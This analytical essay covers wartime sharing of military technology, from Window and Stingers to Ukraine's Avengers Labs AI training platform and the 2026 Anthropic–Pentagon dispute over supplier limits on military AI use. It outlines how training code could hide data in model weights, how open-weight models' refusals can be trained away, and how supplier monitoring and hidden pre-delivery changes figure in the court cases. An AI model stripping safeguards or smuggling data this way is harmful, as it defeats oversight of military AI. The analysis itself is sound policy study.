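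*The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, the official history by Webster and Frankland (1961), covers the next sixteen months. Window was already common gossip in the air force and had inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. In October 1942 an intelligence report called it "certain" that the Germans understood the principle. Tizard thought this settled the matter, but the head of Fighter Command still feared for his night fighters, and Bomber Command's representative did not press for Window at the meeting that November. When a conference recommended it in April 1943, the strips in production turned out to be too few and the wrong size. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed Window again until after the invasion of Sicily.

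Meanwhile, between 1 April and 14 July 1943, Britain lost 858 bombers and Germany lost 27. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, estimated that Window might have saved 230 British bombers and 16 German ones. On 15 July, Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still objected to its use. Churchill took responsibility for the decision, and British bombers first dropped Window on 24 July, over Hamburg.

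The delay probably caused the loss of fewer crews than Portal thought. He put the figure at about a third of the losses he was counting, and the air staff's similar estimate assumed that German radar-guided fighters and guns would achieve nothing once Window was in use. The share of bombers that failed to return fell from 4.7 percent in the previous campaign to 4.1 percent in the four months after Window arrived. That drop understates Window's benefit, because the bombers were flying deeper into Germany and losses had been rising. The share that came back damaged fell much further, from 11.5 to 6.6 percent, though lighter gun defences at many targets also helped.

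Churchill judged the timing less harshly in *The Hinge of Fate*. He wrote that nobody could be sure how strong the German bombers were, and that on the whole Britain released Window "at about the right time". Britain and Germany had each been hiding the device from an enemy that already knew about it. Churchill reported that a German technician had proposed the same thing and that Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had impounded all the papers.

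Commanders handled the proximity fuze more flexibly. This small radio in the nose of a shell detonated the charge as the shell passed close to an aircraft, so gunners no longer had to guess the time of flight. American air force generals feared that the enemy would recover a fuze and use it against Allied planes. Allen recounts that the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the American and British war effort, therefore banned the fuze wherever the enemy could pick one up. Duds were common, but those fired at sea sank, so the enemy could not recover them.

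The navy thus had the fuze long before the army did. In 1943 about a quarter of American naval anti-aircraft rounds carried it, and according to NavWeaps those rounds made 51 percent of the kills, roughly three times as many per round as ordinary shells. The Allies sometimes used the fuzes away from open water. Ships fired them to defend the beachheads at Salerno and Anzio, and two destroyers used some against the defenders of Tarawa. In 1944 British gunners on the coast were given them to use against German flying bombs, because there too the duds fell into the sea. According to Naval Gazing (2020), the army's artillery had to wait until planners judged that it was too late in the war for the enemy to respond. Library of War's *The Proximity Fuze* dates this to December 1944.

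The Allies kept the radio fuze secret from the enemy but shared it with each other. British gunners were using American fuzes months before the American army was allowed to fire them on land in Europe. It is unclear how much this ban achieved, because scientists in several countries had thought of a radio fuze, but only the Allies managed to make a reliable one in quantity.

### Missiles for Afghan fighters

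In 1986 the Reagan administration began sending Stingers, shoulder-fired missiles that home in on an aircraft's heat, to Afghan guerrillas fighting Soviet troops. The Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in '80s* later reported that the government was sharply divided over the risk but under considerable pressure from Congress to send them. By December, United Nations officials estimated that the guerrillas were destroying one Soviet aircraft a day.

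Many Americans believed that Stinger missiles had driven the Soviet army out of Afghanistan. Small Wars Journal disputes this, and the Iran Times cites documents showing that the Soviet leadership had decided to leave before the first Stinger arrived. If so, the United States gained less from the missiles than it expected when it accepted the risk of supplying them.

After the Soviet withdrawal, the United States offered $100,000 or more for each missile. It recovered "only a few dozen" of the several hundred it had sent, according to the Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015). Afghan fighters prized them as weapons and status symbols. Some went to rebels in Tajikistan, Chechnya and Algeria, and a former head of Pakistani intelligence said Iran had seized at least 16. In 2001, as American troops prepared to enter Afghanistan, US intelligence believed the Taliban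 still had about 100. Some of the recovered missiles had worked when officials tested them.

Few of the attacks on airliners that officials feared had happened by 2004. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, counted only one attack outside a war zone with a shoulder-fired missile of any make. That attack took place at Mombasa in 2002, and it missed.

Weapons technology also leaked from trusted buyers. Slate reported that the Soviet Union built a near copy of the Stinger from design data and parts stolen from the army of Greece, a NATO member. The Pentagon was supposed to do an annual count of every Stinger it had sold abroad, but in one country its inspectors found about 30 percent more missiles than its records in the United States showed.

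### What decided the cases

| Case | Who would receive it | Could the enemy copy it? | When would secrecy stop mattering? | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft patents, 1917 | Domestic firms | The patents were already public | It never mattered | The pool lasted until 1975 |
| Magnetron, 1940 | A friendly neutral state | Yes, if it got hold of one | Not for years | Britain could not take it back |
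| Stingers, 1986 | Guerrillas with their own aims | Yes, but it used a Greek leak | Not for years | The US recovered a few dozen |
| Window, 1942–43 | The enemy, on first use | Yes, almost at once | It largely had by October 1942 | None once in use |
| Proximity fuze, 1943–44 | The enemy, through duds | Possibly, given time | Near the end of the war | Held by limiting where crews fired it |
| Atomic data, 1946 | A close wartime ally | Only through a leak | Not for years | Congress stopped the official flow |

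Trust is a surprisingly poor predictor of whether governments share weapons technology. The United States armed guerrillas it did not trust and withheld technology from its closest ally. Need is a better predictor, because each government that shared had an urgent need for something only the recipient could supply, whether aircraft, radar sets or men willing to shoot at Soviet helicopters. War creates such needs, and in that sense these cases support the claim that it favours sharing.

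Fear that the enemy would copy a weapon was decisive only for Window and the fuze, and in both cases commanders were worried about using the weapon, not about sharing it. The choice also depended on whose interests were well represented. Fighter Command and Morrison, who would have had to deal with German copies of Window, argued hard against using it. The bomber crews harmed by the delay had a weak advocate in 1942.

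### When a copy costs nothing

Each Stinger that the United States bought back meant one fewer in Afghanistan, but someone selling back a guidance program could keep a copy. The Atomic Energy Act is a closer parallel to shared code, because Congress could stop the sharing of new information but British scientists kept what they had already learned on the wartime project.

The need for manufacturing also slowed the spread of older technologies. Britain gave away the magnetron because it was short of factories, and knowing how the radio fuze worked was not enough to mass-produce it. AI software does not need a factory, although the drones that run it still have to be manufactured.

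Of the six, Window is the most like software, because anyone who understood the idea could make it for almost nothing. But the Germans gained little from using it in the winter of 1943–44, because they had few bombers left to protect. Copying Window was of little use without aircraft. That kind of limit is less reassuring with drones, because an armed group that could never have bought a bomber fleet can buy several hundred small drones.

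## How Ukraine shares battlefield data, software and drone designs

Like Britain in 1940, Ukraine is fighting a larger enemy, knows things its allies don't, and needs their money and factories. Tizard's team took British blueprints and prototypes to Washington, but Ukraine lets foreign firms learn from its combat footage without handing the footage over. It licenses some drone designs for production abroad. It uses foreign guidance modules whose code stays secret, and flies many of its drones on free software that Russia can also download.

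### From a drone camera to a trained model

Firms use the footage to train AI models through Avengers Labs, a platform run by the Ukrainian defence ministry. Most of the data comes from DELTA, a system built by the same team, in which Ukrainian units share what they see on the battlefield. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a collection of 5 million annotated frames, to which the ministry keeps adding. By September 2026 the platform held more than 5 million frames and sensor data on more than 6 million detected objects, according to YAC News' *British defence firms get access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs* (2026).

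A scene filmed over the front reaches a company's model in six steps:

1. *Collection.* Daylight and thermal cameras on Ukrainian drones film the battlefield, and the video goes into DELTA.
2. *Annotation.* Labellers mark the objects in selected frames, including tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry, Shahed-type attack drones and reconnaissance drones.
3. *Anonymisation and delay.* The ministry anonymises the material and holds it back for a while, so that it does not endanger troops who are still fighting.
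4. *Admission.* A company applies and the ministry checks it. Its owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, and it must not own a business there, be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. If it passes, it signs a licence.
5. *Training.* The company sends its code to the platform, and the training runs there. The code shows the model a frame, compares the model's guess with the label and adjusts the weights, over and over. It then checks the result on other labelled frames.
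6. *Use.* The company builds the trained model into a product, such as a drone's guidance software.

Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media that developers "cannot copy or extract the data itself" (*How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*). The trained models evidently do leave the platform in some form, because *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) reports that three products from the platform are already in use at the front. Officials have been much clearer about who keeps the footage than about who owns a model trained on it.

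The ministry also limits each company to the part of the collection relevant to its task, according to CEPA, an American think tank on European security. Ruslan Prylypko, of the volunteer technology group Aerorozvidka, told CEPA that a firm that wants to intercept Shahed drones, for example, needs thousands of pictures of them from different angles but doesn't need pictures of tanks or trenches.

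The delay protects soldiers, but it also makes the models less up to date, because Russian crews keep adding cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles. Suppose a new kind of cage stays common for two months before it is replaced. If the ministry holds footage back for one month, a company can train against that cage for only half of its useful life. With a two-month delay, the company would always be training against the previous kind of cage. Ukraine's own analysts, who see the video live in DELTA, don't have this problem.

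It is hard to say how good the resulting software is. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, its own detector, trained on the Avengers collection, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. Judging its accuracy also requires knowing how often it marks harmless objects, because a detector that marked almost everything would find nearly all the targets. The ministry also says such tools have cut the time analysts spend searching photos and video by up to 90 percent, which is a best-case figure.

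The three Avengers products at the front are also a small part of what Ukraine uses, which includes dozens of AI and computer vision systems according to the ministry's figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Opens AI Dataroom With Real Battlefield Data for Defense Companies*. Most of these systems must have come from elsewhere, so Avengers Labs has yet to show that it matters as much as its size suggests.

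### The British agreement and what was new in it

Britain invited companies to compete for places on Avengers Labs eight months after Ukraine's first offer to its allies. On 21 January 2026 the Financial Times reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, then the new defence minister, would let allies train models on combat data, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine to Share Battlefield Data to Allies, Fueling AI-Driven and Defense Systems*. That month the Ukrainian defence technology cluster Brave1 launched the Dataroom, a smaller secure platform mainly for software that detects and intercepts drones.

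On 12 March the government approved access for arms manufacturers, and Fedorov announced that allies could take part. Interfax-Ukraine reported that the prime minister, Yuliia Svyrydenko, called it a new format of cooperation between the state, Ukrainian arms makers and international partners. In April Ukraine announced a partnership with Germany that covered data from DELTA and other military systems (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*).

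Britain followed on 24 August, when President Volodymyr Zelensky and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed a partnership on military AI in Kyiv. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* says that each country keeps sovereignty over its own data and that national law on intellectual property and exports applies. It creates no legal obligations. On 25 September the two defence ministries announced that, under the partnership, up to 12 British companies, chosen by competition, may train and test models on Avengers Labs. The chosen companies would have to wait until Ukraine had finished its export control procedures, which its ministry expected to take a few weeks.

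The British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, called this "world-first access to real battlefield data". That is too strong, because Britain and Ukraine had already agreed in June 2025 to feed data sets from the front into British production lines, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). Approved users in Ukraine, the United States and other NATO countries can also consult a separate collection of Ukrainian combat footage, described in UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage*.

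Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before but had never let a foreign country use the system it uses to train its own models. The new arrangement may give Ukraine tighter control over its data in one respect, because British companies on Avengers Labs can use far more footage without keeping any of it, whereas allies that received copies of earlier data sets still have them.

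The British ministry wants systems that keep working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable, including swarms that a few operators can direct. A defence source told Janes that Britain was also considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

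The work might proceed along the lines of a British tender from the same month. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* (2026) invites suppliers to build the vision software for a swarm of autonomous drones over land. The ministry judges suppliers by how well their models detect military objects, and successful ones would move on to more representative data and live exercises, with a third stage in early 2027. The taskforce that sponsors the tender also runs the Avengers competition, but the tender does not mention Ukraine, so the two may be separate.

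These requirements affect operational control. Myronenko said that AI detects a target and recommends an attack, but the operator decides. The ministry lists two common uses for models trained on its data. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself on the final approach. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target on its own and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The same labelled data on tanks can be used to train models for both. An operator cannot approve a target over a link that jamming has cut, so the second use fits Myronenko's description only if the link holds or if "deciding" means choosing the area in advance.

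Some of the first results have little to do with drones. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes pilot projects involving three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that will protect a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors". The government suggests that airports, prisons and railways could use it later. Another project is exploring low-power AI chips for drones and robots. The fibre-optic sensor, built partly on data from the war, was intended for use against protesters in Britain before the first company had won a place on Avengers Labs, although the project involves no loss of control over a weapon.

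### What a model reveals about footage that never left

Keeping the footage in one place makes it harder to steal. More than 30 Ukrainian companies use Avengers Labs, and up to 12 British ones will join them. If all 42 had their own copy, and each ran the independent 5 percent yearly risk of theft assumed earlier for firms that share a design, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 88 percent. Avengers Labs keeps a single copy instead. UNITED24 Media reports that the platform follows American security guidelines and has yearly outside audits. A successful break-in would still expose all the footage at once.

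The companies take away a set of weights, which SIPRI describes as essentially the "knowledge" of a model. In principle, someone with the weights can reconstruct training data from them, but the model's size limits how much. If a drone's recognition model takes up 10 megabytes, a reasonable size for a small onboard computer, and was trained on 5 million frames, it has 2 bytes per frame, about enough to store two letters of text. That is too little to hold the footage, but since 2 bytes is only an average, the model may still have memorised a few unusual pictures.

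A less demanding method relies on the fact that models tend to be more confident about pictures they were trained on than about similar new ones. Someone who already has a particular frame can run it through the model and use that confidence to guess whether the ministry used the frame. Russia might learn this way that a certain Ukrainian drone filmed a certain vehicle, but after anonymisation and a delay, that would rarely be worth the effort.

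Malicious training code is a more serious risk, because the company writes the code that the platform runs. Such code could hide pictures in the model's weights. A 10-megabyte model might hold 2.5 million weights of 4 bytes each, and the last 2 bytes of each weight usually have little effect on what the model does. Those bytes could hold 5 megabytes, or about 50 compressed frames of 100 kilobytes each. A thief would need a great many models to steal a useful part of the collection, but could take 50 carefully chosen frames in one. The ministry can guard against this by inspecting the code or by rounding off the weights before it releases a model.

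A larger leak requires no trick, because anyone who has a good recognition model can run it on their own unlabelled video to mark the tanks. This produces a new annotated collection, with some mistakes, that never passed through Ukraine's platform. Much of the value of the Avengers data is in the labelling, and whoever holds a model trained on it gets some of that value. However, the new collection could contain only what its owner had filmed, so a firm with no footage of Russian air defence systems could not produce labelled examples of them this way.

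An enemy can also find the model's blind spots by testing it with paint and netting, as already described. The platform protects the pictures well, but it gives much less protection to the ability to recognise what is in them. Since a weapon needs that ability rather than the pictures, the ban on downloads does more for the safety of Ukrainian troops and Ukraine's bargaining position than for control over where the capability ends up.

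### A secret module in thousands of drones

Most guidance software in Ukrainian drones comes installed on purchased hardware. Auterion, an American company with roots in Switzerland and Germany, makes Skynode S, a small computer that fits into many kinds of drone. It can keep steering a drone toward a moving target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. In July 2025 Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 strike kits built around the computer under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 a kit. Germany has funded an order of Shrike attack drones that use the company's technology.

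Auterion does not publish its guidance software, but it built the product on PX4, an open-source autopilot that its co-founder Lorenz Meier began as a student in Zurich. PX4's licence allows companies to keep their additions to the code secret. ArduPilot and Betaflight have a stricter licence, under which anyone who passes on a modified version must offer the recipients its source code. A firm that sells modified ArduPilot to the Ukrainian army therefore has to offer the code only to the army, and an army that modifies the program for its own use does not have to share the code with anyone. Manufacturers and armies can thus use published code in weapons for years without publishing any of their improvements.

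Fewer people can study secret code, but drone crews can use software without reading its code, so a closed product can spread as widely as an open one. A module that works in many airframes becomes more valuable to its maker with each airframe that uses it, so Auterion, like The Fourth Law, has reason to put its product in as many drones as possible. That incentive would exist in peacetime too, but the war created a customer for 33,000 units at once.

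Auterion and the American government still have to approve the buyers, but the Russian army also gets modules from drones that come down behind its lines. If one kit in a hundred landed there intact, Russian engineers would have 330 to take apart. They would learn mostly about the hardware if Skynode S's software is as well protected as the VGI-9's. Skynode S is an example of how a government can distribute a capability to thousands of crews while only one company knows how to build it.

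### Free flight code in Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones in Operation Spiderweb. The drones flew on ArduPilot, which is open-source autopilot software. The SBU had smuggled them into Russia in wooden cabins on the backs of trucks. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, and the drones took off close to the parked bombers. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of those.

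The pilots were far away and controlled the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, which delay both video and commands. If the video arrives half a second late, a drone flying at 15 metres a second is already 7.5 metres past the point its pilot sees. Someone flying an ordinary FPV drone by hand has to correct its tilt constantly, and would probably crash it with that delay. ArduPilot makes those corrections on board, so the pilot only has to direct where the drone goes. The software reads the drone's motion sensors hundreds of times a second and adjusts the motors to keep it level and at the same height between commands.

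Ukrainian planners chose the bases, and Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. ArduPilot did not find the bombers or decide to attack them. The SBU said drones that lost their signal used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route. ArduPilot routinely flies drones along planned routes, such as when they survey farmland. Recognising a particular part of a bomber would take separate software with its own training data, which ArduPilot does not supply.

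ArduPilot is the clearest example of publication among the software Ukraine uses, and the war did not cause it to be published. Hobbyists started the project in the late 2000s to fly model aircraft. Its developers did not choose the SBU as a recipient and could not have denied it access, whatever responsibility they may bear for later uses.

It is less clear how much the free code mattered. Ukraine had PX4 and its own skilled programmers, among other substitutes, and could probably have carried out the attack without ArduPilot at a higher cost. Zelensky said that planning and carrying out the operation took more than eighteen months. Most of that time presumably went into getting people, trucks and explosives into position in Russia. An armed group that copied the software would have solved only the easiest part of the problem. A group attacking a target close to home would have much less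 smuggling to do, however, so the software would be a larger share of the work.

### Designs for sale and factories abroad

Ukraine first shared complete drone designs within the country. A March 2025 law allows the transfer of defence designs to private companies for production, and another, from November, covers the ownership of intellectual property created during military service, according to CEPA. The second law matters because soldiers often modify drones or invent new parts, and a factory will hesitate to produce an invention if it does not know whether the soldier, the unit or the state owns it.

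Zelensky proposed a "Drone Deal" to President Donald Trump in July 2025, under which the United States would buy Ukrainian drones and Ukraine would buy American weapons. Ukraine has since used the name for agreements with other countries. It offers drones, designs and experience, and seeks money, weapons and places to manufacture in return. Despite American interest, export hurdles still slowed the Pentagon's drone contest in 2026, after a year of talk about such a deal.

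After the June 2025 agreement with Britain on technology data sets, Ukraine licensed the design of Octopus, an interceptor drone that hunts Shaheds, for production in Britain. British engineers need the drawings, parts list and software to build it, and they will also learn why the Ukrainians rejected other designs. This gives Britain much more than a company takes away from Avengers Labs, and Ukraine could not get it back by cancelling the licence. In exchange, Ukraine gets the drones from factories that Russia is not bombing, which is roughly what Britain wanted from American factories in 1940.

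Ukraine also receives military technology from abroad. Shortly before the August signing, Burnham announced that the missile maker MBDA could release classified information on the British components of SCALP, a long-range missile, so that Ukraine could assemble it locally. Because Ukraine is under attack, Britain is accepting the risk that Russia will capture or steal the information.

By March 2026, Ukraine had also sent anti-drone specialists to four Middle Eastern countries that wanted help against Iranian Shaheds, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). CEPA puts the number of personnel at more than 200. These specialists can share what they know without leaving design drawings behind. Ukraine can recall them at any time, although the hosts will keep what they have learned.

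The war has both encouraged and restricted Ukrainian exports. For most of the period since the full-scale invasion of 2022, Ukraine kept nearly all of its weapons production for its own army, and it has opened exports only gradually and under state control. The argument for caution is that a drone sold abroad is one fewer at the front, unless the money pays for more than one replacement. Licensed production avoids this trade-off because the foreign factory makes additional drones.

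Re-export is harder to control, since a partner may want to sell what it has learned to make. Under the August declaration, Britain and Ukraine will extend the results of their partnership to "trusted allies and partners" by mutual agreement. Each government therefore has a say over the next recipient, but this is only a political commitment, because the declaration is not legally binding. Binding limits have to come from the individual licences and each country's export law. The clause also allows for more recipients from the start. Germany already has its own data agreement, and every further partner will have allies that it trusts more than Ukraine trusts them.

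### Why officials say they share

Ukrainian officials mostly give military reasons for sharing. Fedorov said that partners would help Ukraine develop autonomous systems faster, and that the country "must outperform Russia in every technological cycle". Svyrydenko cited strong demand from companies and the benefit to the armed forces. Reuters added that Ukraine wants to keep its allies interested and paying in the fifth year of the war, a motive that officials are less likely to stress.

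The British reasons are more mixed. Streeting spoke of deterring enemies and strengthening Ukraine. Burnham also promised growth "in every postcode", and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of "sovereign capability here in Britain". Some of this sounds like industrial policy, and Britain might have wanted the data for that purpose even if it had no war of its own to prepare for.

These statements are sales pitches as well as explanations, but the agreements fit them fairly well. War has made Ukraine more willing to share with firms and governments that can give it something in return, which supports the claim that rivalry raises the value of sharing. Almost all of this sharing is selective. Ukraine checks the companies, keeps the footage and negotiates over the designs. The published material is mainly flight code and general-purpose vision models, which people outside the war released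 for other reasons.

None of the officials argued for publishing the footage, and the wartime motive for sharing it also gives them a reason not to. Britain offers Ukraine its universities, companies and political support partly because it can't get five million labelled frames of a modern war anywhere else. If Ukraine put the frames online, its allies could use them without giving anything in return, and Russia could use them too.

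## Open-weight models and the loss of supplier restrictions

Ukraine can close a company's account on Avengers Labs because the footage stays on a Ukrainian platform. AI companies have similar control over an army's use of their language models while the models run on the companies' own servers. Language models are software that reads and writes text, and military staffs use them to summarise intelligence and draft plans. A company loses most of that control once the army has the model's weights and can run the model itself. In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, over how far a supplier may restrict military use. It then removed Claude from most of its classified systems and signed up other suppliers, two of them for open-weight models.

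### What a supplier can enforce

Suppose an intelligence officer asks a model to compile files on thousands of people who attended a protest. A supplier that objects to such uses can forbid them in the contract, flag them with monitoring software, train the model to refuse them, or withdraw the service. How well each measure works depends on where the model runs.

| Means of restriction | Supplier runs the model | Closed model on the customer's network | Open weights |
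|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier can look for breaches | The supplier relies on the customer's honesty | A licence may forbid military use, but the publisher rarely knows who the users are |
| Monitoring | The supplier can watch requests | The supplier may see nothing | None |
| Refusals | The supplier can adjust them at any time | They stay as they are until a new model arrives | The user can train them away |
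| Withdrawal | The supplier can stop the service at once | The supplier can withhold new versions | The publisher can stop releasing new versions |

The Pentagon used Claude on its own classified networks, so Anthropic was in the weaker position shown in the third column. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's limits on military use as purely contractual. Software scored each prompt for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic also could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered. A delivered model stayed the same until a new one replaced it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each replacement first.

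Anthropic had therefore already lost much of the control that a supplier gives up by releasing open weights. It still had its contract, any refusals it had trained into the model, and the option of withholding the next version. That option gave it some leverage, because a leading model can fall behind within months.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimated that removing the safeguards from one powerful Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

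OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, chose an arrangement closer to the second column for its classified work. It told the Pentagon that it would supply models only through the cloud, with its safeguards in place and its engineers with security clearances involved. According to ExecutiveGov, it refused to put models on edge devices, such as the computers on drones in the field, because that could lead to autonomous lethal weapons.

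But OpenAI also publishes open-weight models. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) reports that American forces and defence contractors were interested in these models because they could run them offline and customise them. OpenAI cannot keep its published models off military hardware, as it can with its best models.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these two limits as a security risk at the time, since it had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months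 of vetting while they were in force.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

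The disagreement widened beyond one contract in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a strategy that required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services, as Defense One (2026) reported. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential, even though the supply-chain label would have marked it as a danger to national security.

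Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The formal letter with the supply-chain label arrived the same day.

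The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticising official views on AI. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

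On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

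Lin and Katsas were partly addressing different concerns. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that this was possible, and by then the government had stopped relying on the idea that Anthropic had a backdoor. Katsas worried about what Anthropic might build into a model before delivering it, which the lack of a backdoor does not rule out. Testing before deployment would catch some of these changes, but perhaps not a well-hidden one. The same concern applies to any model whose training the customer did not control, including one with open weights.

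On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number to base a prediction on. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar its use in defence work.

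War had already weakened Anthropic's position in April, when the appeals court refused to suspend the label while the case continued. The court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". The second concern would have carried less weight in peacetime.

### The agreements of May 2026

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon said it would keep building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". The Air Force wants the common interface for its drone wingmen to do the same.

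The Pentagon's agreements with Nvidia and Reflection were for open models. Nvidia's covers Nemotron, a family of open-weight models that can carry out tasks on their own. Reflection, a start-up in which Nvidia is an investor, had not released any model when it signed, according to To Vima's *Top AI Companies Agree to Pentagon Deals for Classified Work*. The Pentagon was therefore partly securing early access to models it expected to want.

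Many of the companies that signed said their agreements included commitments against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon answered that it would not do these illegal things anyway and that companies should trust it. If the law sets the limit, government lawyers will usually be the first to decide where it lies, and perhaps the only ones when the work is secret. Anthropic wanted both bans to apply even where the law allowed the use. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater".

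The dispute may have driven the Pentagon to open weights, since nobody can attach new conditions to a model it has already downloaded. Michael came close to saying so in May, when he told CNBC that relying on one partner was irresponsible and that this partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted". He said the Pentagon had therefore found several suppliers, both proprietary and open source, and described the open-source part as a new effort (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*).

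Some of the shift to open-weight models began earlier, however. Interest in OpenAI's open-weight models dates from November 2025 at the latest, more than three months before the label. Talks with Anthropic had begun by then, but people cited security, offline use and customisation, which would have mattered even without a dispute. Hegseth's January strategy called for open-architecture systems, though these need not contain open-weight models. The US military had also reportedly been using Llama.

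In September, Michael called relying on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the chosen model might have fallen behind its competitors. His point is sound, although he had an interest in making the break with Anthropic look like good planning.

The models that replaced Claude are better evidence than anyone's account of motives. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September. Michael praised ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as the replacements on Maven, the military's main system for analysing battlefield data, which Palantir runs. The Pentagon got the terms it wanted from the makers of closed models, so it did not need open weights to escape Anthropic's restrictions.

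Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that the label accelerated a shift to open weights but did not cause it, since open models were already cheap and nearly as good. The preprint dates from 9 March, before the Pentagon's later purchases. Its conclusion still seems about right, except that most of the acceleration so far has been towards more suppliers, whether or not their models are open. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a presidential memorandum in June also directed national security agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors and to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology.

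Open weights can give a buyer a model that no supplier can withdraw, which a second closed supplier cannot offer. Palantir is using Nemotron to build custom models for government agencies on systems cut off from outside networks. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* explains that the agencies can train these models on their own data and own the resulting weights. Most of NVIDIA's examples are civilian, though, such as food safety and highway maintenance, and the company sells the chips that the models run on.

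### A check on the state or a private veto

The case for letting suppliers restrict military use starts with their technical knowledge. A company that has trained and tested a model knows a good deal about how it fails, and a missile maker could reasonably refuse to certify a missile for a range at which it had missed. Amodei made this argument about autonomous warfare in January 2026, writing that the proposed limits were based on how the models behave, not on second-guessing military expertise.

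There is also a political case for supplier restrictions, which is more contentious. Law often lags behind technology, and a secret surveillance programme may run for years before a court hears of it. Soldiers and officials have sometimes restrained such programmes because a government needs many of them to cooperate. If a model does the work of a thousand analysts, the government no longer needs those analysts to cooperate, but a supplier's refusal would restore one small obstacle.

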